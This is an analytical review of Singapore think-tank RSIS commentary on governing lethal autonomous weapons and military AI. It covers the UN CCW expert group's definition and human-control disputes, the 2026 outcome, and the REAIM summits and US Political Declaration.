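# RSIS commentary on autonomous weapons governance and responsible military AI

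## RSIS and the forums it writes about

The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) is a graduate school and think tank at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Some of its researchers write short papers on how states try to govern autonomous weapons and other military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). They follow three international efforts in particular: talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN weapons treaty; summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM); and a US-led Political Declaration on military AI. Only the Geneva talks could lead to a treaty or protocol that is legally binding on the states that join it.

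Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are, as a working description, weapons that can select and engage a target without human intervention once activated. States have no agreed definition, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) notes in its *Overview of the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023), and they still dispute the wording in Geneva. Kelvin Wong (2021), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: No Law for LAWS?*, contrasts LAWS with some existing air defence systems, which identify and track incoming threats and calculate the best response by themselves but still need a person to order the launch. With LAWS, nobody gives that order for the particular target.

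International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians. States accept that these rules cover autonomous weapons, but disagree about whether the rules are enough and how much control a person must keep for an attack to comply with them.

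### The school, its papers and its authors

RSIS began as the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS), which Tony Tan, then Singapore's deputy prime minister and defence minister, set up in 1996 to inform policymakers about the uncertainty in Asia after the Cold War, according to RSIS's *Building the Foundations*. Its first director, S. R. Nathan, had earlier led the foreign ministry and the defence ministry's intelligence division. RSIS (2021) describes the institute's brief as asking difficult, "even inconvenient", questions about national security. The wider school opened in 2007 and took its name from Singapore's first foreign minister. IDSS remains the oldest and largest of its five research centres, according to RSIS's *About the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS)*.

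RSIS has kept its official ties. Tan now chairs the board of governors, which sets the school's objectives and approves its plans and budgets. The university's trustees appoint the board, and RSIS's *Board of Governors* page lists fifteen people for 2025 and 2026. Four are serving senior civil servants: the head of Singapore's civil service and the permanent secretaries, or top officials, for defence, foreign affairs and home affairs. Most of the others come from universities, business and other policy institutes. RSIS calls itself autonomous and also lists "national agencies" among its research partners.

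Most of the school's writing on military AI appears in two series. The RSIS Commentary series draws on the whole school and on outside contributors. A notice reproduced with RSIS's *Defending Singapore Against Foreign Interference* (2019) calls it a platform for "timely and, where appropriate, policy-relevant commentary". IDSS Papers come from a single institute and are numbered separately, but they also cover a wide range of subjects. The list in RSIS's *IDSS Papers* for late 2024 includes Turkish humanitarian diplomacy and the legal status of maritime drones. The two series are hard to tell apart, and the standard notice on IDSS Papers even calls them "commentaries". That notice also states that the authors' views are their own and do not represent the institute's official position, and Commentaries carry the same line about the school. RSIS therefore has no position of its own on autonomous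 weapons, and its papers are not government statements.

Most of these people have worked in the Military Transformations Programme, which IDSS started in 2003 to study how armed forces develop and adopt disruptive technologies. RSIS's *Military Transformations Programme* page lists governance and norms, military innovation, and competition between militaries as research priorities. Manoj Harjani coordinates the programme. He came from Singapore's public service, where he worked on long-term trends and scenario planning, and he has written on the REAIM summits and on talks between China and the United States. Mei Ching Liu follows the Geneva talks and the legal questions around them. Wichuta Teeratanabodee wrote the programme's March 2023 paper on the first REAIM summit. Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman works in IDSS's Regional Security Architecture Programme and writes about defence technology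 from the perspective of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Michael Raska, an assistant professor, published widely on AI and military innovation while in the Military Transformations Programme, but by mid-2026 its staff list did not include him or Teeratanabodee.

The programme also takes part in the processes its staff analyse. It observed both 2025 sessions of the Geneva expert group (Liu, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). It co-organised a REAIM consultation for Asia in February 2024. A year later it ran a three-day workshop on IHL and LAWS with Singapore's defence ministry and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. Officials from 16 countries attended, according to RSIS's *Asia-Pacific Consultation on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2025). They worked through four scenarios for the use of LAWS, including on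 land and at sea, and considered what safeguards each would need, such as a mechanism that makes the weapon deactivate or destroy itself. On the final day they discussed how to characterise LAWS, what measures would secure compliance with IHL, and what an outcome document should contain.

In 2024, Raska joined the expert advisory group of the Global Commission on REAIM, which the Dutch government set up to help develop norms. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) runs the commission's secretariat, and his profile there also lists research and teaching for Singapore's defence ministry and every branch of its armed forces.

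Because the programme attended the discussions, Liu could describe how delegations' positions shifted between March and September 2025. Taking part also gives RSIS writers a stake in the forums they cover. *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (Harjani, 2025) looks for ways to give the second summit's document more effect. Among other steps, it suggests that endorsing states pay to expand the Global Commission's mandate, and it raises the idea of making the regional consultations permanent. These proposals may be good, but when Harjani made them, a colleague was advising the commission and the programme had helped to run one of the consultations.

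### The forums

The CCW dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It consists of a framework convention and, so far, five protocols, each covering a particular type of weapon or effect, so a rule on LAWS could take the form of a sixth. Robert in den Bosch, speaking as chair of the Geneva expert group, said in his May 2025 briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that the CCW had 128 parties. He stressed that they include all the major military powers, which is not true of some other weapons treaties.

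RSIS papers differ on when the LAWS talks began, partly because the talks changed form. UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* gives the order of events. The parties decided in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts, and such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference agreed to create the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Liu dates the GGE's meetings from 2016, the year of that decision. At its first session the group concluded that IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including LAWS. It affirmed ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019. In 2021 it met for 20 days and adopted no substantive report. In 2023 the parties gave the GGE a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and to report to the Review Conference of late 2026. The group was to prepare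 for a possible agreement, binding or not, but had no authority to negotiate a treaty.

The GGE decides by consensus, so a single objecting state can stop a decision. An earlier mandate applies the rule to both the group's work and the adoption of its report (UNODA, 2022). Because disarmament directly affects national security, many states have regarded consensus as essential to outcomes that are credible and that governments will carry out (UNODA, 2026). In den Bosch also told delegates that it was better to take longer and keep everybody on board than to reach a quick fix with little support among militarily significant states. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots says the forum has produced nothing tangible in over a decade and that its members could not even agree on their own rules of procedure. These views can both be true, since the rule helps keep the major powers in the talks but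 also lets any one of them prevent a result.

The UN General Assembly can act by majority vote, as the Carnegie Council, a US ethics institute, points out in comparing it with the CCW. All UN members can vote there, including those outside the CCW. Austria led resolutions on LAWS in 2023 and 2024, which Liu credits with leading to a conference in Vienna in 2024 and two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025. These resolutions are not binding, though a majority could also vote to open treaty negotiations outside the CCW. Supporters of a treaty have so far been cautious about using that power. Stop Killer Robots counted 161 states behind the 2024 resolution but complained that a few militarised states had weakened it, so that formal work towards an instrument stayed inside the CCW for the time being. Sponsors who want the military powers' support have reason to compromise even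 though no state has a veto in the Assembly.

REAIM is a series of summits, not based on a treaty, that the Netherlands and South Korea began in The Hague in February 2023. Governments and other interested groups attend. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, Singapore's defence minister said that 57 countries, including the United States and China, had endorsed the first summit's closing document (Ministry of Defence [MINDEF], 2024). Singapore co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea, the Netherlands, Kenya and the United Kingdom, and more than 60 countries endorsed its outcome. The GGE's mandate is limited to weapons, while REAIM covers military AI in general, including decision support systems, which are software that recommends targets or actions while a person formally decides.

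The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Like REAIM, it is wide in scope and voluntary, but it is a statement by governments about their own conduct. Such a declaration is much easier to conclude than a CCW protocol because a state that dislikes the text can stay out without stopping the others. It is also easier to abandon, since endorsing it creates a political commitment but no treaty obligation.

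### Commentary from 2019 to 2021

Before its staff began writing about the summits, RSIS published several Commentaries on more basic questions. In *AI: Could It Be More Ethical than Humans?* (December 2019), Richard Bitzinger, a former head of the Military Transformations Programme, asks whether machines might behave better than soldiers. He starts with the burdens of remote control. Drones need satellites or relay aircraft, constant attention and skilled pilots, who tire. By March 2009 the US Air Force had lost 70 Predator drones in crashes, only four of them to enemy fire. AI could relieve the operators, and letting it decide when to strike would then be a small further step. Keeping a person at a "kill switch" would guard against a massacre, but in Bitzinger's view it would also defeat much of the purpose of handing over the task, which was to remove human error.

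Bitzinger then argues that soldiers loot, shoot prisoners and brutalise civilians, and that their societies often excuse them. He cites My Lai, Abu Ghraib and presidential pardons for convicted war criminals. A machine is no more ethical than its programmers, he argues, but it might follow its rules more rigidly. He concedes that such a system would need highly reliable ways to tell civilians from military targets, that bias or an adversary's interference could corrupt it, and that it might come to avoid errors so strictly that it never attacked. The need to identify civilians weakens his argument more than he acknowledges, because a rule against shooting them is useless if the machine cannot recognise them. Bitzinger offers no evidence that a machine could, so he is comparing real soldiers with a hypothetical machine.

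Two outside authors, Andrea Gilli of the NATO Defence College and Mauro Gilli of ETH Zurich, published *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* in November 2020. They begin with the problem that some states want arms control to avoid unintended escalation, while others want to keep critical technology from their rivals, and one agreement can hardly serve both aims. They then divide AI into algorithms, data and hardware and ask what a government could control in each.

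General-purpose algorithms come from the commercial world and anyone can adapt them, so restrictions would fail and would damage relations with industry. Restrictions are more feasible for algorithms designed for a specific military task, because few actors can build them. General training datasets are also hard to monitor, while highly specialised ones are easier to monitor and in some cases already fall under export restrictions. The rising cost of semiconductor plants has concentrated hardware production in a few firms, which gives governments a point of control. Even hardware controls are uncertain, however, because tight ones might eventually break up the concentration they depend on.

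Their conclusion, that arms control for AI must be narrow to be effective, follows from this sorting. But it leaves a large gap, because such a regime would not cover a weapon built from ordinary commercial software. The Geneva talks focus instead on what a weapon does and how a force uses it, whatever its components.

Wong, an analyst at the defence intelligence company Janes and a former RSIS researcher, wrote in August 2021, as delegates from some 50 countries met in Geneva. He judged a ban unlikely for two reasons. First, the CCW worked by consensus, which slowed it and limited its decisions to what every state would accept. Second, most of the states that wanted a ban could not build the weapons, and the states that could build them opposed one. Russia and the United States called a treaty "premature". The military advantages he lists explain this opposition. Autonomous weapons shorten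 the time from detection to attack, can keep working when an enemy jams communications, and allow a force to use large numbers at once without an operator for each.

Flávio Damico, the Brazilian diplomat who chaired the GGE in 2022 and 2023, later described a mechanism behind Wong's second reason. *Navigating Uncertainty* (Harjani and Liu, 2025) reproduces a keynote in which he compared disarmament to trade negotiations. He argued that the public consumes security but cannot easily measure it, whereas a defence industry knows exactly what a treaty would cost in lost budgets. The industry therefore tends to capture the national position, and states with large defence industries negotiate conservatively.

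China does not fit this pattern well. Wong's list of 31 countries calling for a ban, taken from Human Rights Watch, includes China, which was also developing such systems. Wong concluded that China's stated intent had little substance. But the wording he quotes allows a simpler reading, since in April 2018 China called for a ban on the *use* of fully autonomous weapons, which would leave a state free to develop them.

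Wong's forecast has held up well. The GGE ended 2021 without a substantive report, and as late as October 2025 Liu wrote that no international regulation specifically governs LAWS. Wong's count of 31 is a poorer guide to what states would accept, because it measures support for a complete ban. By 2025 the GGE was working on a draft that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, which many states that had never asked for a ban could consider.

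## The UN talks on autonomous weapons: definition, human control and the prospects of a treaty

Delegates call the GGE's draft the "rolling text". Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, introduced it in July 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. In May 2025 he outlined its five parts: a working characterisation of LAWS, the application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility and accountability. Most of the trouble that RSIS authors describe arose over two of these subjects, what counts as a LAWS and what people must still do when a force uses one.

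### The definition

The May 2025 version described a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "select and engage a target" without a human user intervening in those tasks. "Engage" here means attack. In her October 2025 paper, subtitled *A Long Road Ahead*, Mei Ching Liu reports two disputes about this wording.

One dispute was over the word "lethal". In March 2025 delegations argued about whether to say "lethal autonomous weapon systems" or just "autonomous weapon systems", and by September the states that disliked "lethal" seemed willing to accept it. Liu thinks they moved because of a proposal to widen its meaning to include injuries and damage to objects. Observers at the meeting still objected that IHL has no concept of lethality and that it protects civilians from death and injury and their property from damage. Liu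 and Harjani (2026), in *Divergence and the Way Forward*, report that the compromise had weakened by March 2026, when the states that wanted "lethal" also wanted it to refer only to effects on people.

The other dispute was over the word "identify". States broadly agreed that a LAWS selects and engages targets, but not on whether it must also identify them, or whether a weapon had to perform all three functions to count as one. They also disagreed on what the word meant. Some took it to cover everything from finding a new target to matching the intended one, while others meant only classifying a target as the intended one. In November 2024 the group provisionally agreed on "identify and/or select, and engage", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). "Identify" was absent from the May 2025 draft but had returned by December, when the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) used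 "identify, select, and engage".

These changes affect which weapons the definition covers. Suppose a crew sends a drone to patrol an area, and without further human input it detects the signal of an unmanned radar, recognises the type, chooses the radar as its target and destroys it. This drone identifies, selects and engages, so all three wordings cover it. Suppose instead that the crew gives a simpler drone the coordinates of six radars, and the drone chooses which to strike according to its remaining fuel, without checking what is there. It selects and engages but does not identify, so a definition that requires all three functions excludes it. If the crew picks the radar and the drone only flies to it, none of the three wordings covers the drone.

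The word "lethal" matters in this example because nobody is at the radar. The December 2025 text settled the point by adding that a weapon stays within the definition even if a force uses it only to damage or destroy objects. A definition limited to effects on people could exclude both drones. That would depend largely on whether the test was the harm done in a particular attack or the harm the weapon could do, since a warhead that destroys a radar can also kill a person. In the table, "lethal" includes damage to objects except in the last row.

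| Wording | Drone that searches for a radar | Drone that chooses among six known sites |
|---|---|---|
| "identify and/or select, and engage" (November 2024) | Covered | Covered |
| "select and engage" (May 2025) | Covered | Covered |
| "identify, select, and engage" (December 2025) | Covered | Not covered |
| Any of these, if "lethal" means harm actually done to people | Not covered | Not covered |

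Liu and Harjani cite LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that US forces used against Iran in February 2026, to show that the challenges of LAWS are "far from theoretical". They say it navigates autonomously towards a target and detonates on impact, but unless it also chooses what to hit, it falls outside the definition in every version of the text.

The GGE finally agreed on a definition in September 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold IHL, had urged states not to narrow the draft definition, which it called "workable and principled" (ICRC 2026). According to a United Nations transcript of the session, some delegations feared that one change might exclude "fire-and-forget" weapons, which need no guidance from their operators after launch. Shortly before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch read out the group's understanding of the definition. The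 automatic United Nations transcript of 4 September shows that the test was based on what a system can do. The group had considered tests based on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt them.

In den Bosch also distinguished between a class of targets, from which the system itself chooses what to attack, and a specific group, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen. The searching drone, ordered to attack any radar of a certain type, therefore stays within the definition. The six known sites look more like a specific group, so the simpler drone probably remains outside it. In den Bosch also said that any use of a system with the relevant capability counts, which suggests that it does not matter whether the radar has a crew. On that reading, the states that wanted to limit the definition to effects on people did not succeed,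 although "lethal" stayed in the name.

### Human judgement and control

People can control a LAWS only by setting limits beforehand or by calling it off. The December 2025 text took this approach, describing "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary for compliance with international law and listing measures to secure it. A force should use LAWS under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations. It should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly, including by learning in real time, without human intervention. The force should be able to deactivate it in time or rely on a self-destruct or self-disabling mechanism.

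For the radar-hunting drone, a commander would have to choose the type of radar to target, set the patrol's boundaries and duration, and cap the number of strikes, but nobody would have to approve individual strikes.

Some states objected that the phrase was ambiguous. Liu and Harjani call this the major point of contention and say it arose because IHL has never defined these terms, although the GGE agreed in its 2019 and 2023 reports that human judgement and control were important. Liu reports that supporters conceded the phrase was not an established principle of IHL but argued that the group should not avoid developing the law to deal with LAWS.

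The objection is fair if applied to the phrase alone, but weaker against the list of measures, which is fairly concrete about what a commander should restrict. However, the text introduced the list with "should" and left each force to judge what counted as adequate or timely, so a state could accept all of it and change little.

States still disagreed about human control in September 2026, after agreeing on a text that refers to "control and human judgment". Russia told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that human control was important but that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves, according to the automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the application of international law. A few days earlier,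 Türkiye had stated for the record that the references to control set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control in every phase of use. If Russia and Türkiye are right about what they accepted, the shared requirement adds little to existing international humanitarian law.

Liu and Harjani identified the key question for the future as whether existing international humanitarian law is sufficient or needs further development. States agree that the Group of Governmental Experts should clarify how the law applies to lethal autonomous weapons systems, but disagree about whether it should also add to the law. In practice, clarifying the law is hard to distinguish from adding to it. One government can regard a time limit on a drone's patrol as part of the existing duty to take precautions, while another sees it as a new restriction.

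### The forecast and Austria's resolution

In October 2025 Liu forecast that the GGE would probably fail to reach consensus in 2026. She argued that the group had to agree on the elements of an instrument by consensus before it could recommend a treaty, and that states disagreed about the definition of autonomous weapons, human control and whether a binding instrument was necessary at all. Even if the group succeeded, she wrote, negotiations on a binding instrument might not begin until after 2026, which would miss UN Secretary-General António Guterres's target for concluding one. She reasoned that the group would report to a Review Conference, which the parties hold about every five years in November or December, so negotiations could realistically start only in 2027.

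The premise about the calendar is the weakest. The parties also meet every year, and their 2023 annual meeting gave the GGE its mandate. Another annual meeting could have ordered negotiations. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and the group submitted its statement to that November's annual meeting, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The obstacle was the need for every party to agree, which would have been the same in any year, so supporters of a treaty need not wait until the next Review Conference to try again.

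Liu described three ways the GGE's report might deal with the elements. If the group agreed on them, it could include them and recommend negotiations on a binding instrument, which she thought unlikely. If it did not agree, it could still include them, noting that not every member accepted them but that states could consider them for a future instrument. Or it could leave them out, and a delegation might then submit them to the Review Conference in a working paper. She did not expect such a paper to succeed, because the conference also works by consensus.

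She hoped that a General Assembly resolution might put pressure on the group. Austria's third resolution on LAWS passed the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, by 156 votes to five on 6 November 2025. The United States, Israel, Belarus, Russia and North Korea voted against it. Unlike earlier resolutions, it neither called for negotiations nor mandated further consultations, and Stop Killer Robots said it lacked ambition.

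Liu (December 2025), in *A Realistic Shift in Diplomatic Efforts*, defended the milder resolution, arguing that it created a middle ground between states that want a treaty and states that resist one. India, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania, which had abstained in 2024, voted in favour. Liu gave particular weight to the Baltic states because they face a threat from Russia and have watched autonomy become more important on the battlefield in Ukraine. By dropping the consultations, the resolution also addressed the complaint that Austria was building a rival to the GGE. Australia had told the New York consultations, on behalf of 21 states, that a process outside the GGE "would take us backwards rather than forwards". Liu concluded that the search for another venue lacked support and that states preferred the GGE.

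The votes only partly support this argument. The milder 2025 resolution received five fewer votes than the 161 for the 2024 one, although at least five states that had abstained in 2024 voted for it. At least ten earlier supporters therefore did not vote for it, though some may have missed the vote. The United States was one of them, and as a party to the CCW it can block a decision there. It complained that some of the language did not reflect the consensus in the CCW, and it objected to the plan for another resolution in 2026. A vote for the 2025 text also does not show that a state preferred to avoid consultations in New York, because many of the same governments had voted for those consultations a year before. Australia's statement is better evidence, but it represents the position of only 21 states.

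### The outcome in 2026

The GGE held its last session under its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In March, Liu and Harjani had called full consensus "unrealistic" and advised states to use the months between the sessions to settle their differences. The chair continued the work in that period. UNODA lists a new rolling text dated 5 June and a draft report circulated on 7 July. On the last day, the group adopted by consensus a report that included the elements.

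None of Liu's scenarios quite describes this result. She had paired agreement on the elements with a recommendation to negotiate, but states agreed on the elements without recommending negotiations. The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the group should continue. States that disagreed about a treaty could accept this text because it did not commit them to one. Türkiye, for example, explained that it could accept the report because the elements created no legal obligations and left the nature of any future instrument open.

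They also made the text weaker. In den Bosch called the result "monumental", but Austria found it "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had secured deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria still considered the elements a solid basis for a protocol and asked for a mandate to negotiate one, arguing that another mandate merely to deliberate would resolve nothing.

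Support for that request was wide. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of the convention's 128 parties. Midway through the Review Conference of 16 to 20 November, Stop Killer Robots published a higher figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two figures measure different things, since a state may want a binding instrument without accepting this text as its basis. Both come from an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but AFP also reported a majority for a binding agreement, in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

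Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia held up the agenda on the first day. A clear majority of states then supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 but did not prevail. By Thursday evening, all the proposal's operative parts were in brackets, marking them as disputed. States also argued over whether the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary", a question Liu and Harjani had expected the conference to face.

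During the final night, the proposal changed from a "protocol" to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. the wording was "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold supports a treaty and regards the result as a defeat. His headline blames two countries, though most of the objections he describes from the last night came from Russia. The work will continue until 2028, and the GGE is to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Any party can block that recommendation.

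The new mandate goes a little further than the old one. The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025) described the earlier task as formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", whereas the GGE must now work on the instrument itself. Drafting it line by line may look much like negotiation, even if Russia prefers another term.

Liu correctly predicted that treaty negotiations would not begin by the end of 2026, but she was wrong to expect that the GGE would probably fail to agree. States found it easier to agree on the elements than on whether they needed a treaty. That disagreement, which Liu had mentioned only briefly, stopped the treaty.

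### Explanations for the deadlock

Liu and Harjani attribute the divergence in the GGE to geopolitical tensions and defence industry interests. They describe an "obvious dividing line in the room" between states with large, exporting arms industries and states that only buy weapons. The exporters, they report, hinted that the GGE's work might hamper innovation and access to technology. Liu and Harjani base this on their own observations and name no states.

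Türkiye, a major exporter of drones, fits it well. In its statement of 4 September, the country rejected a binding instrument and insisted that the report must not restrict legitimate research, development and "industrial activities" or require anyone to share source code or training data. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise blames opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia for the weak outcome in November.

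Brazil is an exception, because its manufacturer Embraer sells military aircraft abroad, yet Brazil spoke for the 42 countries that wanted negotiations. An export industry may make a government cautious, but it does not determine the government's position. Whether a state expects to rely on autonomous weapons in war may be a more useful distinction. AFP described the reluctant countries as those that have the technology. In September, Russia argued on military and legal grounds, saying it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and claiming that LAWS could reduce harm in war.

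Geopolitical tension is also an incomplete explanation, because the United States and Russia opposed the same proposals despite being rivals. Each may have feared that the other would break a treaty, or may have wanted to remain free to use these weapons even if it fully trusted the other. Liu and Harjani's observations cannot distinguish between these motives. The difference matters because verification could ease mistrust but would do little to change the position of a state that simply wants the weapons.

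In December 2025 Liu suggested that, if the GGE failed, the General Assembly could open the way to a separate treaty that took over the GGE's elements, as it had opened the way to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Løvold now thinks that states serious about binding rules will have to look outside the CCW. A majority could adopt a treaty there without Russian or American consent, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban treaty, and Liu warned that a separate treaty on autonomous weapons might not win over the states that insist on the CCW.

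## Voluntary commitments on military AI: the REAIM summits and the US Political Declaration

Even a strict treaty on LAWS would leave out much of what armed forces do with AI. In *Military AI Governance*, a June 2024 RSIS paper, Mei Ching Liu argued that the image of the "killer robot" had helped start the UN talks but was now narrowing the debate. She expected forces to make wider use of decision support systems, which rules on LAWS do not cover because a person still decides whether to strike. States' voluntary commitments at the REAIM summits and in the US Political Declaration do cover these systems.

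### Decision support systems

Liu's main example is Lavender, a system that Israel allegedly used in Gaza. It was reportedly trained on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then combined intercepted messages, social media data and other intelligence to estimate how likely a person was to belong to either group. A related system, the Gospel, allegedly identified buildings that militants used. In Ukraine, similar software has analysed radar and thermal images, picked out likely enemy positions and recommended ways to attack them. None of these systems applies force by itself, and Liu complains that observers have nevertheless treated Lavender as an autonomous weapon.

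Liu thinks the difference matters for accountability. With an autonomous weapon, nobody chooses the particular target or the exact time and place of the attack. If the attack is unlawful, the manufacturer, programmer, commander and operator may all have contributed to it, and it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. This is known as the accountability gap. She expects the gap to be smaller with a decision support system because a person has approved the strike.

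But Liu also raises a difficulty with this contrast. Critics of Lavender allege that its operators were only a "rubber stamp", and she accepts that people may defer to a machine until their own part in the decision is redundant. In that case, the officer who approved a strike is still easy to name but much harder to prove guilty of a crime, since guilt usually depends on what a person knew and intended, and the officer may have just trusted a wrong recommendation. Responsibility then shifts towards the people who built the system or decided how quickly officers had to approve its targets, and the problem looks much like the one with autonomous weapons.

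Nominal human approval could also weaken any future rules on LAWS. The GGE's agreed definition covers systems that act without human intervention, so a military might avoid it by adding an operator who approves every target within seconds. This would work only if states counted such approval as "intervention".

Liu also reports the argument that these systems can help commanders comply with IHL by comparing means of attack and estimating harm to civilians. This is compatible with the criticism of Lavender, because software may improve an officer's decision by providing more information beforehand, but leaves less time for each decision if it mainly increases the number made per day.

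Her call for more attention to the subject now looks well judged. According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. After a UN meeting that June, the Asser Institute (2026), a Dutch centre for international law, described growing recognition that decision support systems need separate attention.

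### The three summit documents

Each REAIM summit has ended with a document that governments could endorse. In the first, the Call to Action of February 2023, states acknowledged that adopting AI too slowly could put a military at a disadvantage and that adopting it too early, without enough research and testing, could cause unintended harm. They also invited one another to develop national strategies and principles.

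Teeratanabodee (2023), in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, found three faults in the summit's outcome document. It contained no concrete plans, although a second summit was expected and could have checked progress. It treated all military AI alike, although logistics software and lethal autonomous weapons need different rules. States also gave companies and civil society no part in the drafting, despite stressing their importance. She suggested national or regional roadmaps, scenarios that would sort uses of AI by their autonomy and their effect on civilians, and a wider group of drafters for the next document.

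Her criticisms are sensible, but the vagueness she objected to probably helped the summit attract support. China and the United States both endorsed the Call to Action, and they probably would not have accepted targets that others could track.

The Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action, of September 2024, was more specific. Harjani considered three of its points promising subjects for new norms: human control over the use of nuclear weapons, legal reviews of military AI, and governance of the data on which AI depends. He objected that it came with no guidance on implementation, no institution to do the work and no money. He proposed working groups, each led by one of the five co-hosts. The Global Commission on REAIM would support them, and the endorsing states would pay for that support. He also favoured exploring permanent regional consultations, because smaller states had been able to develop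 their positions at earlier ones and governments might be more willing to pay for a regional body than for a global one over which they had less influence.

Legal reviews are one area where the Blueprint left much to do. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires any state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Harjani notes that few states have the capacity for such reviews and that the protocol does not define how to conduct them. AI makes the reviews harder because it is a general-purpose technology that a reviewer cannot isolate and count like a missile.

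A state reviewing a missile can measure its accuracy and blast radius, and the results should hold for every missile of that model. A program like Lavender is much harder to review, because whether its use respects the rule of distinction depends on the data, on the probability at which the force treats somebody as a militant, and on how long officers have to check each name. All of these can change after the review without anyone acquiring a new weapon. A government might also claim that software which only recommends targets is not a weapon or a means of warfare, and skip the review. Outsiders could hardly check the result of a review, since, as Harjani points out, states have no incentive to open military data to external scrutiny.

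The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. In *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*, Harjani and Liu (2026) compared the summit's document, Pathways to Action, with the final report that the Global Commission had published in September 2025. They found that the document broadly reflected the commission's three guiding principles, which concern international law, structured development and testing, and support for informed human decisions, but took up only two of its five core recommendations.

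| The commission's core recommendation | In Pathways to Action? |
|---|---|
| Base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law | Yes |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life cycle | Yes |
| Conclude a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Establish a permanent mechanism for dialogue | No |
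| Develop a central network of experts to help states build capacity | No |

HCSS (2026), the commission's secretariat, counts the document's reference to the report as a success, but the table shows a more limited one. The two recommendations that states accepted required little beyond what many of them had already endorsed, while the other three would have needed a treaty or new spending. Harjani and Liu suggest that states were wary of the cost of new bodies. Harjani had found the same weakness in the Blueprint a year before.

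Harjani and Liu are not surprised by the nuclear omission either. In 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons, and they infer that these states want no conditions on their arsenals. This explains the lack of a treaty, but not why Pathways to Action was weaker on nuclear weapons than the Blueprint, leaving out the need for human control that the United States had accepted when it endorsed the earlier document.

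### Why fewer states endorsed the third document

By late February 2026, 40 of the 85 states that attended the summit had endorsed Pathways to Action. The number had risen to 45 by July, according to *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026), but was still well below the earlier totals.

| Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (2023) | Nearly 60 | Yes | Yes |
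| Blueprint for Action (2024) | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action (2026) | 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

Harjani and Liu blame a loss of momentum. The summit was due in the second half of 2025 but slipped to 2026, by which time relations between the United States and Europe had worsened over Greenland, Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. They call it "misleading" to explain the change by saying that states had turned to the UN General Assembly, because the Netherlands and South Korea, which started REAIM, also sponsored both Assembly resolutions on military AI. The first, 79/239, passed in 2024 and asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report, which he published in June 2025. The second, 80/58, followed in December 2025 and arranged a three-day exchange of views in Geneva.

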